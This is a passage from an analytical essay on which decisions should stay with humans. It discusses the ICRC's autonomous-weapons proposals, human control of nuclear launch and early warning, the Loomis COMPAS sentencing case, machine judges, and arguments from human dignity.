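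The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks for two provisions missing from the expert group's draft of July 2026. The first is a ban on weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This closely follows the Ottawa treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine, so the ICRC in effect wants to extend the mine ban to devices with better sensors. The second, which earlier drafts had contained, would limit targets to those that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars.

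The table applies these two provisions to six weapons, leaving aside the separate treaties on mines.

| Weapon | Does a human approve each attack? | Result under the ICRC's provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | No | Forbidden |
| Drone that attacks anyone carrying a rifle | No | Forbidden |
| Mine that any heavy vehicle sets off | No | Forbidden, since a bus could set it off |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles | No | Permitted with restrictions |
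| Drone that attacks military radars | No | Permitted with restrictions |
| Missile fired at a person whom software put on a list | Yes | Not covered |

The proposal's line does not depend on whether a weapon kills people. A tank has a crew of three or four and a warship may carry 200 sailors, so a machine that destroys either will kill people. The proposal permits an anti-tank weapon that kills four soldiers at a time but not a weapon that shoots a single soldier.

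The ICRC's main reason is that an object's status is more stable than a person's. A tank is a military target all day, whereas a soldier stops being a lawful target when he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. A sensor that detects a man with a rifle may not detect that he is trying to surrender. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which machines could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It gives a similar reason for limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. A civilian bus that carried troops in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon, and a weapon activated in between would not detect the change.

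It also warns that armed groups and criminals might get hold of weapons built to attack people, and that police forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

Better technology would weaken some of these reasons and strengthen others. If software learned to recognise surrender as reliably as a careful soldier does, much of the argument from legal error would disappear. But weapons that reliably find and kill people would be more attractive to a criminal or a dictator, especially if they became cheap. The ICRC could therefore still defend its proposed ban after the machines had become accurate, but as arms control rather than as a judgement about what machines do badly.

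The distinction between persons and objects is an imperfect way to prevent unlawful attacks. A warship's crew can surrender too, and a drone that targets ships might miss the signal. The ICRC claims only that the risk is significantly lower for objects that are military by nature. It uses a clear rule that anyone can apply, based on what triggers the weapon, as a proxy for a risk that varies from battle to battle.

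The ICRC's other proposed ban is on unpredictable weapons, but unpredictability is a matter of degree. Suppose a drone attacks military radars but sometimes mistakes civilian transmitters for them, and there is on average one such transmitter in every 500 square kilometres. If an officer sends it to search five square kilometres, there is about a 1% chance that it will find one. If she sends the same drone, with the same software, to search 5,000 square kilometres, she should expect it to find about ten. For this reason the ICRC has also long asked for limits on the area and duration of an attack, but any specific limit would be arbitrary.

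### Dignity and death by algorithm

Many supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons would keep it even if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers. In 2023, Egypt's representative told the First Committee that an algorithm must not fully control decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The philosopher Peter Asaro's 2012 article *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* developed an argument for this view. Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made a similar argument to the Human Rights Council in 2013.

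1. To kill someone without weighing the reasons for and against it is arbitrary, even in war.
2. Only a being that understands what a human life is worth can weigh those reasons.
3. A machine compares sensor readings with a target profile and has no such understanding.
4. When a machine selects and kills someone, nobody has weighed the reasons for that death.
5. Killing a person in this way treats them as a thing and violates their dignity.

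Heyns added that a machine has no life to lose. In later work he stressed that an algorithm's target has nobody to appeal to for mercy, as a person facing a soldier still does. He thought that if letting machines decide whom to kill is wrong in itself, no technical competence could justify it.

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher replied in a 2016 essay, *Are Autonomous Weapons Systems a Threat to Human Dignity?*, that these weapons are no worse in this respect than conventional ones. A crew launching a cruise missile from a thousand kilometres away know nothing about the people in the building it hits, and nobody weighs the reasons for each death under an artillery barrage. If the argument rules out autonomous weapons, it seems to rule out most of modern warfare too.

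Asaro could answer that the missile crew's commander decided to strike that building at that time and could ask who might be inside. This is a real difference from sending a machine to search a province for a week, but it is also a difference in what the commander knows. An officer who sends a radar-hunting drone to one hillside for ten minutes may know as much as the missile crew's commander. On this answer, the dignity argument no longer rules out machines selecting targets, only commanders launching attacks whose results they cannot foresee, which is close to the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons.

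Human soldiers do not always treat people with dignity. In 2006, a US Army mental health team surveyed American troops in Iraq, and only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. A frightened or vengeful soldier can fire without thinking about the person in front of him, and can humiliate a prisoner in ways a machine would not. Partly on such grounds, the roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that autonomous weapons might one day behave more humanely than soldiers, since they need not fear for their own survival.

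A defender of the dignity argument can say that a soldier who kills from contempt wrongs his victim by failing in a duty he could have fulfilled, whereas a machine could not have done better. This explains why people blame the soldier and not the machine, but it is a poor reason for the victim to prefer the soldier. If soldiers clearing a town would kill three civilians and a machine would kill one, the defender has to accept two more deaths so that the victims are killed by someone capable of respect. Heyns accepted that kind of conclusion, but many people would not, at least where the soldiers were unlikely to show that respect.

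The hope of mercy is the strongest part of the argument at close range. Soldiers sometimes hold their fire when they see that an enemy is wounded, unarmed or very young. Commanders could program a machine to spare people who appear to be surrendering, but not to spare someone for a reason nobody had thought of. Losing the chance of mercy matters little to people under bombardment, who have nobody to appeal to anyway, but it matters a lot to a man at a checkpoint.

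The robot ethicist Amanda Sharkey concluded in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019) that autonomous weapons can violate dignity in several senses, but that other weapons and technologies do so too. She advised campaigners to also cite the weapons' difficulty in complying with the law and their effects on international stability. That advice seems right, though sharing a fault with other weapons does not excuse it. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons forbids soldiers to blind an enemy with a laser designed for that purpose, although they may lawfully shoot him. The ICRC cites that ban as a precedent because governments agreed on it before armies had widely adopted the weapon. But states banned blinding lasers to prevent needless suffering, so the precedent does not show that being killed by a machine is worse than being killed another way.

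The dignity argument also fits badly with the ICRC's line between targeting people and targeting equipment. If a machine wrongs a rifleman by killing him without understanding the value of his life, it wrongs a tank's crew in the same way. Defenders could reply that the machine reduced only the rifleman to a target profile, since the other profile described a tank. That matches the intuition that hunting people differs from destroying equipment. But the machine understands the value of the crew's lives no better, and it is hard to see why the distinction should matter to them.

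### Human control and the list of targets

Many governments and campaigners call for meaningful human control, the idea from which Robbins started, instead of a list of forbidden weapons. The British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate in 2013. Meaningful human control of weapons requires a person to direct the use of force with enough knowledge and time to affect what happens. The July draft required human judgement and control and described practical measures for it, which the ICRC asked states to keep. The American directive uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is more open to argument.

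Requiring a person to approve each strike may not ensure such control. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used software called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources in Israeli intelligence said that officers knew about 10% of the identifications were wrong, and often spent about 20 seconds on each one, mainly to check that the target was a man. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

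The procedure reported in Gaza is a useful test case, whether or not the reports are accurate. Suppose software lists 100 men as targets and 10 of them are civilians. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name finishes in 33 minutes, but if he checks only that the target is male, he approves all 10 mistakes. An officer who spends half an hour on each file might find most of the civilians, but she would need 50 hours. The army would lose much of the speed it adopted the software to gain.

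A weapon fired on that officer's approval is not autonomous by the usual definition, because a human approved the attack. The ICRC's proposed ban would prohibit a drone that attacks men with rifles but not a missile aimed at a target from the unread list. If the purpose is to ensure that somebody has weighed the reasons for killing a person, the definition is too narrow. The European rules on automated decisions had the same weakness where a loan officer signed whatever the software recommended, though the applicant, unlike someone killed in a strike, could contest the result.

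In September 2026, RBC-Ukraine reported that the American and Russian delegations had removed from the Geneva draft a requirement that a human check targets identified by AI before a strike. A bare requirement to check would not have stopped the 20-second approvals, but it would have given lawyers a rule to enforce.

Approval can fail even when the person is conscientious. In March 2003, the software of an American Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. Humans can also introduce the error. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people, the ship's computer had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members who believed they were under attack reported that it was descending.

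*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for human control, neither of which depends on who fires the weapon. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and at least one of those people must understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for it. An officer who sends a radar-hunting drone to a hillside she has studied may meet both conditions without approving the strike. An officer who signs the list of 100 names may fail the second because he does not know when the software is likely to be wrong.

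This account describes what people want from human control better than a signature requirement does, but it is much harder to write into a treaty, because inspectors cannot see how well an officer understood a weapon or how long she thought. An advantage of the ICRC's rule is that inspectors could check whether a weapon is built to attack when it detects people. That check may become harder, since an army could update the software of a drone that recognises tanks so that it recognises people.

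Military practice also makes human approval of each attack less attractive. Enemy jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that finishes the attack alone doesn't need that link. Ukrainian experts told RBC-Ukraine that operators increasingly assign a task to a group of drones instead of flying each one. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that, according to activists, forces have already used drones that choose their own targets in a few places, but not yet widely. Governments that expect to need these weapons have a reason not to promise human approval.

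### Why the presidents could agree on nuclear launch

On 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though their countries had not agreed on a treaty about drones. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022.

Nuclear launch avoids most of the difficulties that critics find in reserving other decisions for humans. Its stakes, irreversibility and death toll put it far above any plausible cut-off, so nobody needs to say exactly where the cut-off is. It is also a single, identifiable decision, whereas a war may involve thousands of drone attacks a day. The agreement to reserve it for humans did not require a shared philosophy, since someone who cares only about error and someone who cares only about dignity could both accept it.

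Self-interest probably mattered more. A president who lets software launch nuclear weapons gives up the most important power of the office, and a fault could start a war. Neither country would save much labour or gain much speed by removing one person from a decision that its leaders hope never to take. In drone warfare, by contrast, an army that requires human approval may lose battles to one that doesn't. The presidents' statement was also easy to agree to, because it included no inspections and required neither side to dismantle anything.

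The main military argument for automating a launch is that a country could still retaliate if an attack on its leaders left nobody to give the order. The Soviet Union built a system for this, called Perimeter, which could pass on launch orders if sensors detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership. In most accounts, officers in a bunker take the last step, so even its designers seem to have wanted a human involved.

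States found it harder to agree on the systems around the launch decision. In 2025, Mexico proposed a UN resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Its stated concern was that AI could reduce human oversight and distort decisions, according to *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4*, a newsletter by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The First Committee adopted the resolution by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the United States, Russia, Britain and France among those against. The General Assembly later passed it by 118 to 9, according to the United Nations. Three of the governments that voted no had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of the launch itself. One likely reason for their opposition is that the resolution covered much more of how their nuclear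 forces work.

### Early warning

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction to his superiors, partly because he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm.

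Petrov had no authority to launch, but it was his job to decide what the warning meant and tell his superiors. A government could give that job to software and still keep its promise that a human will decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The American commitment of 2022 covered more than the presidents' statement, because it kept a human involved in actions critical to both informing the president's decision and carrying it out.

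Relying on the warning is more dangerous than a low false-alarm rate suggests. Suppose a system detects every real attack and gives a false alarm only once in ten years, and the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 in any year. Over 10,000 years, the system would report 10 real attacks and 1,000 false ones, so when the alarm sounds, the probability that an attack is under way is only about 1%. For an alarm to be more likely true than false, false alarms would have to occur less than once in 1,000 years, and nobody can test a system for that long.

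Petrov reasoned in roughly this way when he relied on what he knew about American strategy. Software could make the same calculation if its designers supplied the chance of an attack, so the skill is not unique to humans. But no records exist from which to estimate that chance. Huq would keep decisions about nuclear war from machines because there is too little past data. People have little data from earlier crises to go on either, and Petrov later admitted that he had not been sure.

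A leader who receives a warning that software has already interpreted may be in much the same position as the officer with the list of names. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and after detection and briefings the president might have less than ten minutes to decide. If the screen shows a confirmed attack and a recommended response, the president can refuse, but has little other information on which to base the decision.

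That shortage of time comes partly from policy. Some nuclear plans allow leaders to launch on warning, before incoming missiles can destroy the country's own missiles in the ground. A country with submarines that would survive a first strike can wait until explosions confirm the attack, which preserves the choice of whether to launch. Giving up launch on warning is risky, because the country might lose many of its land-based missiles, and some strategists fear that this would tempt an enemy to strike first. The presidents' statement promised that a human would decide, but it left such plans untouched and so gave that human no more time.

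## Judges, sentencing and the argument from dignity

The complaint that a machine cannot respect the person it acts against is easier to examine in court than in war, because the defendant is present and can speak, and the judge has time to think and already owes the defendant a fair hearing.

### The risk score in the *Loomis* case

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that compares an offender's criminal record and interview answers with data on other offenders. It rates risk from one to ten on three scales, and it rated Loomis high-risk on all three. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to eleven years, six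 of them in prison.

Loomis asked for a new sentence, arguing that he could not check a secret formula, that the scores described groups and not him, and that they took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected these arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) but limited how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Nor may a score be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

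One of the court's reasons was that the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. Wisconsin's corrections department had warned that a young, unemployed offender who was first arrested early and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for violence, even with no violent offence on record. If the score decided the case, the defendant might not have received an individualised sentence. This reason is weaker than it seems, because a judge who refuses probation to someone who has broken it before also relies on how such people usually behave.

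The court's other reason would hold even if the data were better. Sentences are meant to punish and deter as well as to prevent reoffending, and a forecast of future crime does not measure how much punishment someone deserves for a past crime.

### When a score determines a sentence

A factor can determine a decision by being enough to settle it alone, or by combining with other factors to change the result. Suppose a judge refuses probation when the reasons against it total at least ten points, and an offender's crime and record supply eight. A high risk score adds three, so he goes to prison. The score would not have been enough alone, but without it he would have received probation.

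The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge said it would have been the same without COMPAS. That suggests a score must never change the result, in which case there is little reason to show it to the judge. But the court also allowed judges to use scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison, which makes sense only if a score can change the result. Like the California van drivers' bonus, diversion disadvantages those who don't get it. If two offenders have the same record and only the one with the low score avoids prison, the other is in prison because of his score.

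Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule by writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. But anything a judge considers can change the outcome of a close case. The law professor Christopher Slobogin, in ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, expected that a high score would still make a minimum sentence much less likely, other things being equal. Justice Abrahamson, concurring in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, wanted judges to record a meaningful process of reasoning. That record would help an appeal court assess the stated reasons, but it could not show how much the score influenced the judge.

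### Europe's rule and the machine judges that exist

Under Recital 61 of the EU AI Act, final judicial decision-making must remain "a human-driven activity". This applies to a €40 dispute as much as to a murder trial. But recitals are not binding, and no article expressly forbids a court to let software give judgment. The binding provisions classify software that helps judges research facts and law, or apply the law to the facts, as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight. The same applies to software used in this way in out-of-court dispute resolution when the outcome has legal effects.

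Some court systems already process undisputed claims automatically. In Germany, a creditor can apply for a payment order, which a court computer can issue without anyone examining whether the debt exists. A judge looks at the claim only if the debtor objects and one of the parties pursues the case. The procedure is quick and cheap, but a debtor who never opens the letter can end up facing an enforceable order for money she does not owe.

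The best-known example of a machine judge for disputed claims is based on a mistaken report. In 2019, *Wired* reported that Estonia was designing an AI judge for claims of up to €7,000. Legal scholars repeated the story, and *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) opens with it. In 2022, Estonia's justice ministry called the report misleading and said that it was not developing an AI judge but looking for ways to automate procedural steps.

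A private service comes closer. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. The software analyses the claims and evidence and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing. Both sides must agree to use it, and because there are no witnesses, nobody has to judge whether someone is telling the truth. As with the loan officers who sign off on credit decisions, how much the human contributes depends on whether the arbitrator studies the documents or only the draft.

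Crootof thought AI was suited to narrow tasks with clear right answers. Since 2019, language models have weakened that claim because they can handle open-ended arguments. Her point about timing depends less on technology. A designer can try to anticipate the circumstances in which courts will apply a rule, but that differs from having a human consider them when the case arises, perhaps years later and in a different place.

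### Recognition respect

In 1977, the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished two kinds of respect. Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's character or achievements, so people can earn it and lose it. Recognition respect means giving proper weight, when deciding how to act, to the fact that someone is a person. A judge may have lost her esteem for a burglar, but she still owes him recognition respect, and she fails to show it if she sentences him without caring what prison would do to him.

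Susienka bases the case against machine judges on recognition respect.

1. Judges owe justice and respect to the people in their courtrooms because of their role.
2. If a decision will change someone's life, respect requires somebody to bear its moral weight. That means endorsing the decision for this particular person, with an awareness of what it will do to them.
3. Software cannot do this, because it lacks self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability.
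4. An official who merely reports the software's result does not do it either.
5. The defendant is therefore denied respect, even if the sentence is the one a good judge would have chosen.

Suppose two burglars each get 18 months. A judge sentences the first after reading a letter from his daughter, and tells him her reasons for not suspending the sentence. Software sentences the second after processing a similar letter. Weizenbaum would have objected to the software's grounds for the decision. Susienka objects that nobody took responsibility for imposing the sentence on the second burglar.

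The second step is the most open to challenge. If legislators debated what prison does to people before approving the software, they would have given weight to the fact that defendants are persons, as Darwall's definition requires. Susienka could answer that they were thinking about defendants in general, and that someone going through perhaps the worst experience of their life deserves a judgement about their own case. But software that reads the daughter's letter also responds to the individual case. The argument therefore depends on the stronger claim that whoever responds to the letter must be able to understand what losing a father means.

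People's reactions give this claim only limited support. Crootof cites a study that found people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more an AI was involved. But it mattered far more whether the data had been gathered for that decision or came from a third party. People may care more about being judged on the right information than about whether a human judges them.

Human judges also sometimes fail to bear the weight of their decisions. Crootof cites research finding that juvenile court judges in Louisiana gave longer sentences in the week after Louisiana State University's football team unexpectedly lost. A teenager given a longer sentence for that reason did not get the respect owed to him. Susienka can reply, as with the soldier who kills from contempt, that the judge could have done better, and in this case an appeal court can tell the judge so. But whether the teenager is treated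 with respect still depends on which judge he gets.

### The harm to the judge

Susienka fears that leaving grave decisions to software harms the citizens who do it, because they will stop feeling responsible for those decisions. This argument follows the philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracy depended on people feeling responsible for their society. Judges who have to impose a punishment in person are also more likely to keep asking whether the law that requires it is right.

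A judge who has to send a third single mother to prison for a minor benefit fraud may write in her judgment that the law is too harsh, and legislators may read it. Software would impose the same sentences without comment. Crootof describes a related danger, "technological-legal lock-in", in which translating rules into code makes the law harder to change. But software might also make a pattern of harsh sentences easier to find, as with the liver score.

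This second harm builds up over many decisions, and Susienka accepts that it may be less acute in a single case. It therefore does not show that a human must take every decision. A court could leave most routine cases to software and still give its judges enough hard ones to maintain their judgement, much as a Canadian benefits agency could maintain its officers' skills. But this compromise would not prevent the harm to defendants whose cases went to the software.

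### Parking fines and small claims

Susienka limits the argument to high-stakes decisions. This fits the idea of moral weight, because a €40 parking fine has hardly any, and few motorists want an official to reflect on what it will mean to them.

Even minor offences can need interpretation. Crootof mentions an experiment in which groups of coders had to automate speed limit enforcement in New York. A coder has to decide, for example, whether a driver who exceeds the limit, slows down and exceeds it again has committed one offence or two. Such ambiguity is a reason to write the rule carefully and allow appeals, but not to have a person issue every ticket.

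The amount in dispute is a poor measure of the stakes, however. A claim for €900 in unpaid rent may cost a tenant her home, while a €50,000 dispute between two construction companies may not change anyone's life. A court that delegated every claim below €7,000 to software would delegate the tenant's case and reserve the companies' case for a judge. It would do better to reserve evictions, whatever the sum. Similarly, where people can be jailed for not paying fines, software could issue the fine and a judge could decide whether to jail someone who did not pay.

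### Whether a defendant may choose the machine

Susienka would let people choose an AI judge, and gives the example of someone who has suffered biased treatment in a country that applies its laws unfairly. The exception is humane and consistent with recognition respect, since it is hard to respect people by overruling their choice for the sake of their dignity.

Defendants already give up a great deal, as Loomis did when he pleaded guilty and waived his right to a trial. But he could not have chosen his sentencing judge, and there are reasons to treat sentencing differently. Susienka notes that judges also have duties to victims, and a defendant cannot waive respect that the court owes to someone else. If letting a machine decide the sentence also harms the judge and the public, the defendant's consent does not remove that harm. Arbitration between two companies raises neither problem, because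 everyone with a claim to be heard has agreed.

How much weight to give a defendant's waiver of a human judge also depends on the alternative. Suppose a defendant in custody can be sentenced by software tomorrow or by a judge in five months. If he is likely to get three months, he would spend longer in jail waiting for the judge than serving the sentence. Choosing the software would be evidence that he wants to go home, not that he is content to be judged by a machine. A state that offered the option would first have to make its human judges reasonably quick.

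### The judge with a grid

A human decision can involve little judgement. From 1987 until 2005, American federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines laid out as a grid, with the seriousness of the offence on one axis and the defendant's criminal record on the other. An offender at offence level 20 with little or no record faced 33 to 41 months in prison, and a judge could depart from that range only in limited circumstances.

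A legislature could go further and allow only one sentence in each box of its sentencing grid. A judge who found that sentence unjust would still have to impose it. She could not bear its moral weight, because that requires endorsing it for this defendant. She could look him in the eye, explain the law and say that she disagrees with it. That has some value, but it is closer to delivering bad news kindly than to deciding the sentence.

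Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, suggests reserving only original decisions for humans. Original decisions, such as making the rules of a sport, require independent thinking, while derivative decisions, such as a referee's, implement them. If a nurse correctly follows a hospital's flawed guidelines and a patient suffers, responsibility usually falls on those who wrote the guidelines. Alrawashdeh classes judges' decisions as derivative, so on this view software could apply the grid as long as the legislators accepted responsibility for the results.

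This works for a grid with one number in each box, but much less well for ordinary sentencing. A judge who may choose anything from probation to ten years has to decide for herself what the crime deserves. Alrawashdeh admits that the line between the two types is often blurry, and most judges' work contains some of both.

Susienka could accept that the grid fails the test and conclude that mandatory sentences are wrong too. There is a precedent in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), where the US Supreme Court struck down a mandatory death penalty for treating the convicted as a "faceless, undifferentiated mass" instead of as individual human beings, even though human judges and jurors applied the law. However, the Court has mostly refused to extend this reasoning to mandatory prison sentences for adults, so its concern for individuality also depends on the stakes.

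### Stakes, roles and degrees

High stakes are a matter of degree, so somebody has to choose a cut-off. Susienka does not claim to know where it falls and would settle it by public deliberation. Decisions about liberty, health and relationships are the most likely to count as high-stakes.

Reserving certain kinds of decision for humans avoids some of the difficulty. Germany's constitution lets only a judge decide whether the state may keep someone in custody, and the rule applies to two days as well as two years. Custody differs in kind from a fine, so nobody has to set a threshold of severity. But a list of kinds leaves out some decisions that are just as grave, such as taking away a pension, and a category like "health" would include minor ones, such as a request for a different brand of tablets.

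Susienka's other limit, to people whose roles already create obligations, is clearer, since someone either is or is not the defendant's judge. It is weaker when a government sets up something new, such as a compensation scheme that software runs from the first day, because no official has ever had a duty to the applicants that the software could take over. Susienka also says citizens owe something to each other, so the scheme might still count as outsourcing by the public. But citizens have that relationship to everyone the state decides about, so relying on it removes this limit and leaves the stakes as the only one.

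### Whether judges explain themselves better

Defenders of human judges often appeal to explanation instead of dignity. A judge gives reasons, while modern software often cannot give the reasons that produced its result. Huq had already doubted that officials generally owe reasons. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, argues that even an honest and competent judge often does not provide the kind of explanation these defenders demand from machines.

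What they demand, in Cox's terms, is an aligned explanation, in which the reasons that justify a decision are also the ones that produced it. Cox's example is an imaginary lawsuit. An empty self-driving car is heading for a crowd. A woman called Turner hacks it and turns it aside, and it hits a cyclist called Primo, who sues her. The judge is torn between two legal theories:

- Turner must pay, because saving many people does not excuse using one person's body as a mere means.
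- Turner need not pay, because acting to prevent a public disaster is a complete defence.

Suppose a judge thinks each of two theories is 50% likely to be right, and each implies that ruling against it would be an obvious and serious wrong. The judge has no reason to prefer either ruling, so it is rational to toss a coin. But the judge cannot rationally say so in the written opinion, because both theories imply that the case has a clear answer, and an opinion that mentioned the coin would be wrong under either. The judge therefore publishes the reasons for the winning side and omits the coin toss.

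Cox argues that less evenly balanced cases have the same problem, because a judge who hedges between theories will usually have to hide the hedging. Cox accepts that judges sometimes admit to doubt, but holds that doing so has drawbacks. The argument is convincing for hard cases, though Cox does not show how common they are. In easy cases, Cox says, several theories may support the same ruling, so the opinion does not reveal which one the judge follows. That seems a smaller failing, because the reasons given may still be the ones that persuaded the judge.

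Even if a judge's written opinion doesn't reflect the reasoning that led to the ruling, it is useful because an appeal court can test whether the stated reasons justify the ruling. But the court could test a machine's stated reasons in the same way. The *Loomis* case shows how much people take on trust from human judges. The sentencing judge said the risk scores had only reinforced what he already thought, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this although nobody could check whether it was true.

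Cox's argument does not refute Susienka's claim, because a judge can bear the weight of a decision without fully explaining it. The coin is an uncomfortable case for that claim, however, because Primo would hardly feel respected if he found out that he had lost by a coin toss, even though the judge may have lost sleep over his case and taken full responsibility for the result.

### Why "better" may be hard to build in

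Cox also criticizes the reply that people are owed a better decision, whoever makes it, because it assumes that designers know what a better decision is. Software usually needs a fixed objective, and Cox argues that simply picking one is a mistake when people are unsure what judges ought to do.

Suppose a designer of sentencing software is 60% confident that a sentence should match what the offender deserves, and 40% confident that it should do no more than protect the public. For a repeat shoplifter, six months in prison is slightly better than a fine on the first theory, so choosing the fine is an error of size 1. On the second theory, prison is a grave injustice, an error of size 10. Software built on the first theory, because it is more likely, sends the shoplifter to prison.

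- The expected error of prison is 0.4 × 10 = 4.
- The expected error of the fine is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

Choosing the likelier theory in advance ignores how bad the outcome would be if that theory were wrong. The software might also choose prison when desert, the likelier theory, ranks prison and the fine equally, even though the fine would be much better on the other theory.

Engineers could build software that weighs both theories, and Cox notes that researchers are working on machines that allow for uncertainty about human objectives. The objection therefore applies only to a common way of building machines.

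Cox therefore replaces the choice between human and machine with the question of how many cases a single answer to an uncertain issue should cover. If judges tossed a coin in each of 1,000 identical cases, about 500 defendants would get the wrong result, and identical defendants would be treated differently. If a designer tossed it once and built the answer into software, everyone would get the same result, and either none or all 1,000 would be wrong. The average number of errors is the same, but an appeal court is more likely to notice a problem when judgments conflict than when they are uniform.

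Cox thinks a broad scope suits driverless cars, because there is no time to debate in an emergency, but that courts may exist to confront hard cases as they arise. Cox does not claim to have a general answer. Even if courts should proceed case by case, this supports using a human judge only if software cannot reopen the question each time. Legislators also sometimes choose a broad scope for human judges, as they did with the federal sentencing grid.

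### What accuracy cannot explain

The *Loomis* decision restricts the use of COMPAS in two ways. Reports to judges must carry warnings, for example that nobody had validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and the court said a validation study could make that warning unnecessary. The rule that a score may not be determinative rests on the defendant's claim to an individualised sentence, which no validation study would satisfy. Someone who cares only about accuracy can explain the warning but has to treat the rule as temporary.

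The dignity argument also explains why a defendant can have a legitimate complaint about a correct sentence, and why courts spend time on procedures that rarely change the result. American federal judges must let defendants speak before sentencing them, even when the facts and the likely sentence are clear. Software could transcribe the speech and search it for relevant facts, but defendants are allowed to speak partly so that the person with power over them has to listen.

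The argument from dignity does not determine how much accuracy a society should give up to keep human judges. Suppose judges wrongly imprison eight of every hundred people they sentence, and software would wrongly imprison four. Susienka accepts that a society might sometimes reasonably choose the machine, provided it is clear about what it is giving up. Other reasons can then outweigh dignity, and the four people who would have gone free under the software are entitled to ask whether a judge's attention was worth their time in prison.

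## What the cases share and whether an arbitrary line can be justified

In each of the eight cases, somebody picked a feature of decisions and used it to draw a line. The columns headed "Wrongly reserved" and "Wrongly left out" give examples of decisions that critics say fall on the wrong side of that line.

| Case | Criterion | Where the line fell | Wrongly reserved | Wrongly left out | Did somebody have to choose a cut-off? |
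|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value judgements | Whether an output evaluates | Machines describe and humans evaluate, on Robbins's proposal | Sorting junk mail | Stopping the benefits of a claimant who lies unconscious abroad | Only in Robbins's narrower version, for "significant" consequences |
| German administration | Discretion or a margin of appreciation | Officials keep every ruling that involves either | Allowing a café a third table | Refusing a pub licence for lack of "reliability" | No |
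| Article 22 of the GDPR | Legal or similarly significant effects | Humans keep decisions with such effects, with three exceptions | Demanding a small broadcasting fee | Overcharging a million customers by €2 each | Yes, for "significant" |
| California | Discipline or dismissal of an employee | Software alone may not decide | A reprimand that never counts towards anything | Shutting a driver out of an app | Yes, for "primarily relies" |
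| Canada | Impact, turned into points | Humans decide above 50% | Decisions by a harmless system with messy data | Closing the claim of someone who is owed money | Yes, between 50% and 51% |
| Life and death | Whether someone may die | Humans ordinarily decide, according to UNESCO | A defibrillator's shock | A 20-year prison sentence | Yes, for how much the risk of death must change |
| Weapons | Whether a person triggers the attack | No machine attacks people, on the ICRC's proposal | An attack in which soldiers would kill more civilians | A missile fired at a name on an unread list | Only for how unpredictable a weapon may be |
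| Courts | The dignity of the person judged | Humans give every final judgment under Recital 61 | A dispute over €40 | An agency's decision to end a pension | Not for courts, but yes for Susienka's "high stakes" |

Every criterion has an entry in both columns. The pub licence and the driver are strong entries because they count against the reasons lawmakers and campaigners gave. The prison sentence is weaker because UNESCO never claimed that death was the only reason to have a human decide.

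The last column shows a trade-off. Discretion and court judgments are existing legal categories, so using them requires no cut-off. But lawyers developed these categories for other purposes, and the categories leave out decisions that matter just as much to the people affected. Significant effects and Canada's impact score are closer to what people stand to lose, but they come in degrees, so somebody has to choose a cut-off. The trade-off doesn't arise for nuclear launch, a single decision far above any plausible cut-off.

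### Requiring one criterion or all of them

Using several criteria might cover decisions that a single criterion would miss. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, from July 2026, Zeynep Engin and colleagues define a "non-delegable core" of governing decisions that meet at least one of four criteria: they involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or contextual moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance.

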